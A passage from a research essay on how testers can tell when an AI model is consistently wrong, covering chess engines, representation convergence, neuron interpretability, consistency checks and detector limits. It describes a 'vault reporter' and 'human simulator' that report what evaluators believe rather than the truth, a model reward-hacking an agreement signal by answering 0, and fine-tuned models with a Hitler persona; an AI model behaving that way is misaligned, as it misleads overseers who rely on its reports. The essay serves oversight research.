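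v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

for the pairs. They then filtered the results. A concept had to be teachable, which they checked by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and seeing whether this student's choice of moves improved on new ones. It also had to be novel, in the sense that AlphaZero's own games expressed it better than human games did.

Four grandmasters tried positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new positions. Nobody defined the concepts for them in words. The four players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. The players found some of the moves "not natural".

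All four grandmasters improved, so people seem able to learn at least some of the concepts. But judging by the percentages, each stage had only 12 or 16 positions, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without the solutions. The teachability filter also removed concepts that a student program couldn't learn from examples. The study is therefore better evidence that people can learn some alien concepts than that they can learn most of them. Grandmasters scored by choosing AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the program. Agreement matters because AlphaZero is strong at chess, and the evidence for that strength comes from game results.

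In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for human concepts inside a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They used positions labelled by experts to train classifiers to detect six concepts, such as control of the centre or a well-placed knight. In early layers, the best classifiers were right about 80% to 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

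The last layers have to produce a move, and a network may drop information about the centre once it has used it. This is a more ordinary explanation than the drift towards alien thinking that Lomasov and colleagues describe. Their other test is more relevant to the bridges. In Chess960, the back-rank pieces start in random positions, so memorised openings are useless but the principles of good play still hold. Classifiers trained on standard chess lost between about 1 and 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the type of classifier, and the engine's play fell closer to amateur level. The way it had learned to judge positions matched expert judgement on ordinary boards but not on unfamiliar ones.

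### Whether models converge on human concepts

Capable models may all end up with much the same concepts, and those concepts may be ours. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that as models grow more capable, their internal states converge on a shared statistical model of reality. One way to test this is to give two models the same n items and find each item's k nearest neighbours in each model's internal space. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) by chance, about 1% for ten neighbours among a thousand items.

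Other measures compare all the distances at once, and they are easier to inflate. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that chance similarity on such measures grows with the width of the networks relative to the number of items. It also grows when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, because deeper models offer more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which items they paired. After the correction, the apparent global convergence largely disappeared, but agreement about neighbours remained.

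That correction may have gone too far. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, traced the disappearance to taking the best match over layers. For one family of Llama models, the correction turned a rising trend with size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85), but when language models were compared at a fixed layer, the trend kept its sign. They consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the shortest network of links that connects all the items, and finds that relations between items converge even at large scale. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by two such networks joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local measure.

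Similarity between models can also come from how people build them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters using one global measure of similarity. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 against each other, while trained models scored only 0.612.

Comparisons between models and people give a mixed picture. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises work by Du and colleagues, who analysed 4.7 million judgements, by people and two early chat models, about which object was the odd one out. Across 1,854 objects, the models' judgements followed dimensions much like the human ones, such as whether something is related to animals. The gap is larger for figurative language. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) tested several types of sentence,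 including sarcasm and recent slang. It reports that GPT-4's ratings of sentences tracked human ratings well, but that its pattern of similarities among sentences matched people's less well than people's patterns matched each other. Similarly, *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) used brain recordings and found that a model can predict brain activity well while organising and weighting the dimensions of meaning differently from people.

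The bridge model would do well on most of these tests, since they mainly cover typical cases, where its word applies to the same bridges as ours. Two models trained on the same photographs would also resemble each other closely, because both would mistakenly place the 12 bridges with rusted cables among the strong ones.

### Neurons that people can read

If researchers could read the parts of a network directly, they might see that the verdict "sound" depends on cracks. The smallest such parts are neurons, which each output one number. For years most researchers believed that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts, so they trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. Several results from 2026 count against that belief. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's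 computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In one open language model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these outputs had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and the thesis a working hypothesis. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published related results from Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They measured both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

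A neuron that people can understand may still not match a concept that people have. One of Cammarata's neurons first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Shone and Dunlap describe one that adds the name John both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. These groupings are easy to follow once explained but would have been hard to predict. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with a single function depends on what the researcher counts as one function.

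Goodman's problem also applies to descriptions of neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could tell text on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a good result for most purposes, but if someone described the bridge model's crack detector as "fires for weak bridges", the description would be right for 98% of the thousand bridges, and its author would have no reason to change it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour outside the training data, which is where a description like this would fail.

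A model can also be hard to understand as a whole even when its parts are readable. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs in their main model's expert layers while raising its prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same increase in loss in 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, while the number rose about twentyfold.

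### Wrong, or mistranslated

The philosopher Donald Davidson would have doubted that the bridge model is consistently wrong. He argued in essays such as *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983) that it makes no sense to suppose somebody is wrong about nearly everything.

His argument starts with an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can see which sentences the speaker accepts and in what circumstances. But whether she accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what she believes, and the interpreter knows neither. The only way to begin is to assume that she is mostly right about the things around her. If she accepts a certain sentence whenever it rains, the sentence probably means that it is raining. If a translation made her wrong nearly all the time, that would be evidence against the translation. An error also has to be about something,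 and somebody who denied that the earth is round, that it circles the sun and that people live on it would eventually leave us unsure whether he was talking about the earth.

Suppose the interpreter tries two translations of the bridge model's word. If the word means "bears its design load", the model is right about 980 of the 1,000 bridges. If it means "shows no cracks", the model is right about all 1,000, and about the painted bridge as well. The second translation is better by Davidson's principle, so the engineers have misunderstood the word and the model has made no mistake about bridges.

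This seems right about the bridge model as described, but some models in the earlier cases are still wrong. Davidson's argument was about massive error. The dosing model has one wrong exponent and Hale has one false doctrine, and both have enough true beliefs about children, weights and rice to determine what they are talking about. The interpreter also can't simply choose the translation that produces the fewest errors. If we took the dosing model's "the right dose" to mean "the dose in proportion to weight", the model would never be wrong, and children would still get too little medicine. Davidson accepted that a good translation can leave a speaker with errors, as long as we can explain them.

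The rest of a model's behaviour can help show whether it has made a mistake or means something different by a word. Suppose engineers tell the model that a bridge it called sound has failed a load test. If it accepts the result and withdraws its verdict, it was using "sound" to mean strong and was wrong about the bridge. If it replies that the bridge is sound but can't carry a lorry, it means something else by "sound" and the engineers have misunderstood it. The model's reply is weak evidence if it tends to agree with whoever is speaking.

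Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an older version of the difficulty to internal states. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked why a brain state that is usually caused by dogs, and sometimes by a horse in poor light, should mean "dog" and not "dog, or horse in poor light". On the second reading, the state is never mistaken. Correlations can't settle which reading is right, and Landau and Keren point out that similarity between two models' internal states can't either, because it is also a kind of correlation. They instead look for a state's meaning in what it does for the system, a function that a machine could acquire through learning and feedback.

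On that view, the answer depends on how the developers trained the bridge model. If they rewarded it for predicting load tests, the function of its word "sound" is to track strength, and it fails on the 12 rusted bridges. If they rewarded it for matching inspectors who worked only from photographs, the word's function may be to track cracks, and it succeeds. Two identical networks could therefore differ in whether they are wrong. Some philosophers would instead say that a word's meaning depends on the community that uses it. In Tyler Burge's 1979 example, a patient who complains of arthritis in his thigh has a false belief about arthritis, because he means by "arthritis" what doctors mean by it. A language model that learned "sound" from engineers' writing might inherit their meaning in the same way.

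A lorry driver doesn't care whether we call the model's wrong answers false or mistranslated. He reads "sound" as engineers do, and 12 of the 902 bridges that the model calls sound can't bear their design load. If bridge owners notice that painting over cracks gets a bridge passed, they may paint over every crack. The model would then call all 102 weak bridges sound, and its agreement with the engineers would drop from 98% to 89.8%.

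The distinction does matter for the repair. If "sound" mistranslates the model's concept, the developers can replace it with "shows no cracks in photographs". Every answer then becomes true, and the model is a decent crack detector, but the driver still doesn't know which bridges will hold him. If the model has a false belief about strength, the developers need evidence about strength to correct it. They can't make either repair until someone notices the difference.

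### Ways to notice the difference

Engineers testing bridges at random would need about 200 load tests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 12 weak bridges among the 902 that the model classifies as sound. They could do better by testing boundary cases, where the two properties are most likely to differ. If they know that rust can hide in internal cables, and all 12 weak bridges are among 60 with such cables, testing 12 of those 60 gives the same 95% chance. Choosing these cases requires some knowledge of how bridges fail. Chess960's designers similarly knew that shuffling the pieces would make memorised openings useless without changing the principles of play.

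Interventions need far fewer cases. A tester who suspects cracks can expose the bridge model with a pot of paint and one cracked girder. Nobody inspecting photographs of dogs would have suspected the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, because people can't see them. Finding them took a program that searched for alterations that changed the network's classification.

Even a tester who suspects nothing can search for the input that the model rates highest and show it to people. The photograph that the bridge model rates as soundest might be a freshly painted wall. Tigges and colleagues used a similar technique on single neurons, writing texts that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The method has two weaknesses. People can spot only a mismatch they can see, so they would approve a gleaming bridge whose rusted cables are hidden. The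 search may also find a bizarre input that nearly any network would misjudge, which is little evidence of how the model judges ordinary bridges.

Looking inside the model can show which parts produce a verdict. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Choosing a direction in the model's activations only because it is consistent would be riskier, since searches of this kind that were meant to find truth have found political leaning instead.

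An auditor of the bridge model might find neurons that detect cracks and influence whether the model calls a bridge "sound". That alone would prove little, because cracks are real evidence of weakness and a good model would have such neurons too. The auditor would have to switch them off and see whether anything else, such as rust stains or a sagging deck, still affected the verdict. If nothing did, the auditor would know that the verdict depends only on cracks. The auditor would still need load tests to find out how often that verdict is wrong about a bridge's strength.

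## How hard it is to stay consistent while being wrong

The dosing model passed its probes partly because testers asked it only about doses. One objection that applies to all the wrong models above is that facts are connected, so a false belief should conflict with true beliefs somewhere, and a tester who asks enough questions should find the conflict.

### The connectedness objection

Suppose the dosing model has also learned that metabolic rate rises roughly with body weight to the power 0.75, that the body clears this drug at a speed proportional to metabolic rate, and that the dose should be proportional to that speed. When a tester asks how fast a 10 kg child clears the drug compared with a 70 kg adult, the model outputs (10/70)^0.75, or 23% as fast. The child should therefore get 23% of the adult dose, but the model recommends only 14.3%, so the tester can find the contradiction without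 a blood test.

The contradiction alone doesn't show which belief is wrong, but the model's other beliefs may help. To keep its doses, the model would have to give up the 0.75 rule and hold that all animals need the same energy per kilogram. Under the rule, a 20-gram mouse needs about 21 times as much per kilogram as a 4-tonne elephant, and a large training corpus includes a good deal about how much mice eat. Protecting one false belief means changing more and more true ones, until one is too well documented to change. This argument applies to a single mistake, whereas Davidson's was about massive error.

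Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how inconsistent 15 models were when giving probabilities of future stock returns. For each model, they found the adjustment that would make its answers consistent while keeping the largest change to any one answer as small as possible. The size of that largest change is their measure. One model gave 40% and 38.33% to two outcomes that exclude each other, and 81.67% to one or the other happening. The first two add up to 78.33%, so the gap is 3.34 percentage points, and moving each of the three answers by about 1.1 points closes it. Adding questions to the list can never lower the measure, so asking more can reveal further inconsistency but can't hide what was already found.

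If each question had an independent 2% chance of exposing the error, the error would have about a 1.8% chance of going undetected after 200 questions (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018).

### When no clash appears

That estimate fails when one rule generates all the answers, because the questions are then not independent. Asking the dosing model two hundred questions about doses is no more likely to expose it than asking one. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is perfectly coherent whatever events the tester asks about. Unlike a liar, a model that sincerely applies a wrong rule doesn't have to remember its earlier answers to stay consistent.

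An experiment by Fluri and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo a short list of facts about each suspect, asked it whether to grant bail, and then changed the suspect's criminal record. In 78 of 1,560 cases (5%), the model denied bail with one record but granted it with a worse one. When the same model forecast events, the probabilities it gave for a question and its negation added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 52.6% of cases. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but Fluri and colleagues suggest that the short list of facts made it easier for the model to apply a simple rule to bail. They add that its bail decisions were not necessarily legally correct.

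An error can also go undetected because little else depends on it. If a model gets a minor composer's birthday wrong by one day, hardly any other fact conflicts with the wrong date.

The linked beliefs may be wrong too. Suppose the dosing model learned from a bad textbook that the body clears drugs in direct proportion to weight. Its answer would then be that the child clears the drug 14.3% as fast as the adult, which fits its dose exactly. This may still contradict its answers about mice and elephants, but a tester who asks only about patients won't find the contradiction. The objection shows that a contradiction probably exists somewhere, but not that anyone will ask the two questions that reveal it.

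Finally, developers may have trained the model to be consistent. The simplest way is to reward it for giving its own most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that an idealised version of this training pushes the probability of the initially most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the most common answer was wrong much more often on harder tests, where people are also least able to check it.

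*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that learned to answer "0" to every science question. On a problem about dissolving sugar, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy collapsed at about the time the reward for agreement suddenly jumped. Training on agreement does not always fail this way, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* describes the question of when it works as unsettled.

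The Qwen model was consistent only in the way its training rewarded. Comparing its working with its final answer would have exposed the problem. Improving a model's results on one consistency check often does not improve the others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a model trained to forecast, whose violations fell by 15% overall but rose by 46% on negation.

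Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train language models for self-consistency much more broadly. Errors would be harder to detect in a model trained on many consistency checks at once. The vault reporter that learned to look consistent is the extreme case.

### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human player. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They picked pairs of positions that should have the same rating and counted how often Leela's ratings differed by more than a given amount.

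| Check | What should leave the rating unchanged | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | Playing the move Leela thinks best | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
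| Position mirroring | Exchanging White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Small differences were common on two of the checks, though the boards without pawns were randomly generated and unlike most positions in master games. Differences as large as 0.5, a quarter of the whole scale, were rare, occurring in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%). In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because the move let White force checkmate.

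More search reduced these failures slowly. Leela normally examined 400 positions before giving a rating. Examining eight times as many cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the check and the threshold. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. If this trend continued, a thousandfold reduction in failures would take between 2,000 and 500,000 times as much search.

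Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for board positions where rotation or reflection changed Leela's rating most. The algorithm repeatedly alters the most promising positions and keeps the best results. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did, but fewer small ones, because it selected for large differences.

These results show that great skill does not guarantee consistency. They are weaker evidence about systematic errors, because an engine that overvalued bishops by the same amount everywhere would rate rotated boards equally and pass the mirroring check too. Leela's contradictions come from errors that affect one version of a position more than another, so counting them is little help in estimating how many errors affect both versions equally.

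### Forecasts that do not fit together

Inconsistencies were easy to find in early tests of language models. Paleka and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1-mini for the probabilities of events on prediction markets and of their negations. For 58% of the pairs, its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation.

Newer models pass most of the simple consistency checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two checks, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that entail each other. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated "A and B" as more likely than A alone when tested in English. But they got the order wrong in 29% to 33% of items about how a probability should change as a dose increases. The dose test relies on assumptions about cause and effect as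 well as logic, so some of those answers may be defensible.

Models also become less consistent when questions involve more linked statements. Potash found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were nearly consistent when they inferred a single hidden fact from verbal evidence. When a claim combined several such statements, their direct answers differed from their own case-by-case sums by the equivalent of roughly 15 and 20 percentage points near even odds, respectively.

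Andrews and Sarkar tested the effect of connections more directly by keeping the number of questions fixed and changing only how tightly the questions were linked. In the open model GPT-OSS-120B, tighter links raised inconsistency by about 0.1 percentage points for questions about two stocks and 0.2 points for questions about two days. These increases are small, but the model's average inconsistency on the simplest set of questions was only 0.2 points. This is the best evidence here that connections expose incoherence, although it comes from one model and one subject.

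Across the 15 models, the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, inconsistency varied about a hundredfold between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Stock returns are hard to predict, which may explain the narrow range of Brier scores.

In two studies, models contradicted themselves far less when they were asked related questions together rather than separately. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about related future events. With each question in a separate chat, the answers broke a rule of probability in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and rule. With all the questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. Inconsistency also nearly disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14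 of their basic questions at once. A model that can see its earlier answers can make the later ones fit, even if the first was wrong, so a tester looking for contradictions should use separate chats.

### False pictures created by fine-tuning

If a false view of the world is hard to keep consistent, models that researchers have deliberately made wrong should contradict themselves more than ordinary ones. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models each of 175 questions 20 times. They chose clear questions about important matters so that a change of position couldn't easily be explained by ambiguity or indifference. Another model sorted the replies into incompatible positions.

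The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic held an average of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means complete agreement. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure computer code held about 2.4, and it gave five incompatible identities across its answers to "Who are you?" Another version, fine-tuned on biographical details that match Adolf Hitler's, often answered "Who are you?" with Hitler and was just as likely to give that answer to "Who am I?"

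This supports the objection, but some of the incoherence may come from damage to the models' abilities. The insecure-code model lost 16 percentage points on a standard maths test, and another of the least coherent models lost 20. Most of the others lost no points but still contradicted themselves more than the original model. Models fine-tuned on economics answers with a political slant also became less coherent, but mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored their coherence. Real training data is usually a mixture, so if the slant survived that mixing, a developer could produce a coherent bias by accident.

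### Why random errors vary and learned errors repeat

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a wrong answer has a probability of 60%, the chance that fifteen samples all give it is about 0.05% (0.6¹⁵). If its probability is 99.5%, that chance rises to about 93%.

Training data affects whether a model's wrong answers are consistent. If the training text doesn't mention a minor composer's birthday, the model spreads its probability over many dates and gives different ones when asked again. If a popular website gives the wrong date and other sites copy it, every copy raises the probability of that date. The model then repeats it for the same reason it repeats true facts. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in training data may cause the constant errors they found, but they did not test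 this.

A model can repeat an error perfectly and still contradict it in other answers. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers on all five attempts to 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, so randomness explains little of its incoherence. A model can learn several errors separately, with nothing to make them consistent with each other. When Potash asked questions in three wordings, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average mismatch, but GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while much of Gemini's persisted.

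In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error comes from bias, the tendency to give a particular wrong answer, and how much comes from variance, the tendency to give different answers. In all the models and tasks they tested, variance made up a larger share of the error when the model reasoned for longer. In one family of models, the larger models had a smaller share of error from variance on easy questions, but a similar or larger share on the hardest ones. If that trend continued, stronger models' mistakes on hard problems would vary more, and repeating the question would expose more of them.

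Graham and colleagues dispute the result about size. For multiple-choice questions, they show that the share due to variance is approximately

(1 − p_m) / (1 − p_g),

where p_m is the frequency of the model's most common answer and p_g is the frequency of the right one. A model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1, the maximum, because its most common answer is the right one. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, and the right answer once, scores only 0.125.

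For a set of questions, this fraction is the sum of the numerators divided by the sum of the denominators. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to four questions out of ten and strays from the right answer 20% of the time on the other six. Its score is 1.2/5.2, or 0.23. A larger model that is always wrong on one question and strays 10% of the time on the other nine scores 0.9/1.9, or 0.47. The larger model's score is about twice as high even though it changes its answer less often. Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the original data, and all four showed less variation in the largest models than in the smallest. Their criticism seems right about model size, but it doesn't directly address the finding about longer reasoning.

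### What disagreement between samples cannot detect

Detectors of false answers, often called hallucination detectors, commonly look for disagreement among a model's repeated answers. The one that failed on constant errors in the tests by Tan and colleagues groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all the answers mean the same thing, there is one group with a share of 1, and H is 0. This holds whether the answer is right or wrong, so the detector has nothing to distinguish them. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, lists this as a limit of the whole approach, which fails when a model is overconfident about a fact. It also notes that the results depend on how varied the prompts and samples are.

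Other methods that rely on the model's own confidence have similar trouble. On the constant errors that Tan and colleagues collected, the model gave wrong answers a lower probability than right ones only 46% to 63% of the time. Asking the model whether its answer was true did somewhat better, at 53% to 75%.

These detectors may become less useful as models improve. Suppose a model makes 150 varying errors and 50 constant ones in 1,000 answers. A detector that catches every varying error finds 75% of the mistakes. If a better model makes only 30 varying errors but the same 50 constant ones, the detector finds 38%. The better model is more accurate and looks more reliable, but the detector misses most of its remaining errors. Tan and colleagues saw trends in this direction in older, smaller models.

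Contradictions between answers to different questions are more informative. Potash points out that if a direct answer and a case-by-case sum differ by r in log-odds, their distances from the true value must add up to at least |r|. A large mismatch therefore guarantees a large error in at least one of them, but both could be wrong by the same amount and show no mismatch. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) notes that incoherent forecasts can let a bettor make a guaranteed profit, but this doesn't imply that either of the conflicting forecasts is inaccurate.

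### Whether stronger models will slip

The evidence can be read as reassuring. Even a superhuman chess engine contradicts itself in ways a beginner can recognise, and more search removes these contradictions only gradually. A language model has beliefs about far more subjects, so a false picture has many more chances to conflict with its other beliefs. GPT-OSS-120B showed more incoherence when questions were more tightly linked, and most of the deliberately altered versions of GPT-4.1 contradicted themselves. Greater size doesn't reliably fix this. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that larger models were sometimes less consistent than smaller ones, although this did not mean that they reasoned worse overall.

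The worrying interpretation is that the easiest contradictions to find are disappearing first. Several current models pass checks that GPT-4 and o1-mini often failed. The remaining errors would increasingly be those that meet the conditions above, because one rule produces them, little else depends on them, or the related beliefs are also wrong. Training for consistency could speed this up by removing contradictions without correcting the errors behind them. Many of today's slips are also unrelated to any false picture of the world, so finding them gives little assurance that a tester would detect a model that had such a picture.

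The worrying reading seems more persuasive for any fixed list of checks, because developers can train models on the list and models get better at it even without that training. A tester who keeps inventing new connections to check has a better chance of exposing errors, particularly with an automated search like the one that found Leela's worst failures. But that search relied on the symmetries of the chessboard. To catch the dosing model, a tester must think to ask about metabolism, and the model must have learned the truth about it.

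## Choosing observations that tell the cases apart

Observing the world can expose a model's errors even if the model never contradicts itself. But an observation exposes an error only if the error affects the result, and the five models in the cases above make different errors. In the table, "Error" means the result can show that particular answers are wrong. "Source" means the result can show what the answers depend on, but not which are wrong.

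| Model | Measurement | Later events | Intervention | Change of user | Change of frame | Internal inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing model (wrong rule) | Error | Rarely | Error | No | No | Source |
| Supplement model (user's beliefs) | Error | Error | Error | Source | No | Source |
| Human simulator (evaluators' beliefs) | Error | Error | Error | No | No | Source |
| Dr Hale (unannounced character) | Error | Rarely | Error | No | Source | Source |
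| Bridge model (different concept) | Error | Error | Error | No | No | Source |

"Error" never appears in the last three columns because those tests compare the model only with itself, unless somebody supplies labels.

A tester can expose any of the five models by measuring where the model and the truth differ. Drug levels in small children contradict the dosing model. Existing trial results can contradict the supplement model's answers to Maya. A scale the evaluators never saw can read zero while the human simulator reports a diamond. Some beriberi patients will have eaten rice with no fungus on it, which Hale's doctrine can't explain. A load test can find a bridge with rusted cables.

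Waiting for later events takes little effort, but the tester can't choose them. The planned supplement trial will favour either the 72.5% that Maya heard or the 12.5% that Tom heard. The vault's owners will learn that the diamond is gone if it turns up for sale. A weak bridge may collapse, though perhaps not for decades. The dosing model's error usually goes unnoticed because most new patients are adults of ordinary weight. Hale's error goes unnoticed because the fungus theory and the vitamin theory both predict that patients recover on brown rice.

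A tester can intervene to create a distinguishing case that may not occur on its own. Giving a child a known dose distinguishes between the two dosing rules. Giving the supplement to randomly chosen volunteers removes the concern that buyers differ from non-buyers. Someone who stages a theft knows that the diamond is gone, whatever the camera shows. Feeding birds clean white rice tests the fungus theory directly. An engineer who cuts enough hidden cables in a test bridge knows that it is too weak, while the model still classifies it as sound.

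Changing the user exposes the source of the supplement model's answers because the other four models' answers don't depend on who is asking. Changing the frame exposes Hale only if the character is absent from some settings. Inspecting the models' internals might show that the dosing model multiplies weight by a constant, that the supplement model's answers depend on components carrying the user's opinion, or that the human simulator computes what a viewer would believe. It might also show that Hale's model represents the fungus theory as false, or that the bridge model's verdict depends only on cracks.

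### How many random checks are enough

Suppose a wrong model differs from the truth on a fraction d of questions. A question picked at random misses the error with probability 1 − d, so n independent random checks all miss it with probability

(1 − d)ⁿ.

| Share of questions with a wrong answer (d) | Number of checks (n) | Chance that every check misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 36% |
| 2% | 150 | 5% |
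| 1% | 300 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 74% |

For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the tester needs about 3/d checks. Medical researchers use the same arithmetic in reverse. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* puts the upper 95% limit on its frequency at 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 50 patients, that is 5.8%, compared with 6% from the simpler rule.

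The guide to adverse effects also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. This matters just as much for AI models, because a checker can read a wrong answer without noticing that it is wrong. If the checker catches each wrong answer with probability q, the chance of missing the error altogether rises to (1 − qd)ⁿ. With d = 1%, n = 300 and q = 50%, that chance is 22%, compared with 5% if the checker catches every wrong answer.

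The formula also assumes that the tester draws from all the questions that matter. In practice, testers draw from the ones they can check, where d may be much smaller. A model might be wrong on 5% of hard questions but only 0.1% of checkable ones, and 300 checks would then probably find nothing. If none of the checkable questions are diagnostic, d is zero and the chance of missing the error is 1 for any n. For example, the owners of the vault could check any number of videos from working cameras and learn nothing about how the reporter handles a faked one.

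### How many diagnostic questions are enough

A tester who has a list of hypotheses can do much better than random checking by choosing questions on which they disagree, just as engineers do better by testing bridges with hidden cables. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) proves that sampling only where two hypotheses disagree gives a stronger guarantee of choosing the better one than random sampling does.

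With more suspects, the tester needs more questions. One yes-or-no answer can separate two groups of candidates, and k answers can separate at most 2ᵏ. So picking one of N equally likely candidates takes about

log₂ N

perfect answers, if each question splits the remaining candidates in half. Five candidates need up to three questions, 1,024 need ten, and a million need about twenty. This is the arithmetic behind Burns's estimate of one to three bits.

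Nowak points out that questions that split the candidates in half may not exist. They do exist when the candidates line up in order, like possible exponents for a dosing rule. But suppose a medical model has a false doctrine about exactly one of 1,000 diseases, and nobody knows which. A question about one disease tests only one candidate, so the tester may need 999 questions instead of the ten that halving would take. Asking whether the model is right about all of a given 500 diseases would split the candidates in half, but finding the answer would take 500 observations.

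Wrong labels raise the number further. If each label is wrong with probability p, independently of the rest, an answer carries at most this much information:

C(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

With perfect labels C is 1, and with labels no better than a coin toss it is 0. Let ε be the chance of picking the wrong candidate that the tester is willing to accept. The analysis by Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri (2013), in *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning*, implies that the number of answers needed is roughly

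log₂ N / C(p) + log₂(1/ε) / C₁(p), where C₁(p) = (1 − 2p) log₂[(1 − p)/p].

The first part is the cost of finding the likely winner, and the second is the cost of becoming sure of it. The estimate leaves out smaller terms and assumes that the tester can find a question for every way of dividing the candidates. For 1,024 candidates and ε = 1%, it gives:

| Share of wrong labels | Information per answer | Answers needed |
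|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 10 |
| 5% | 0.71 bits | 16 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 21 |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 61 |
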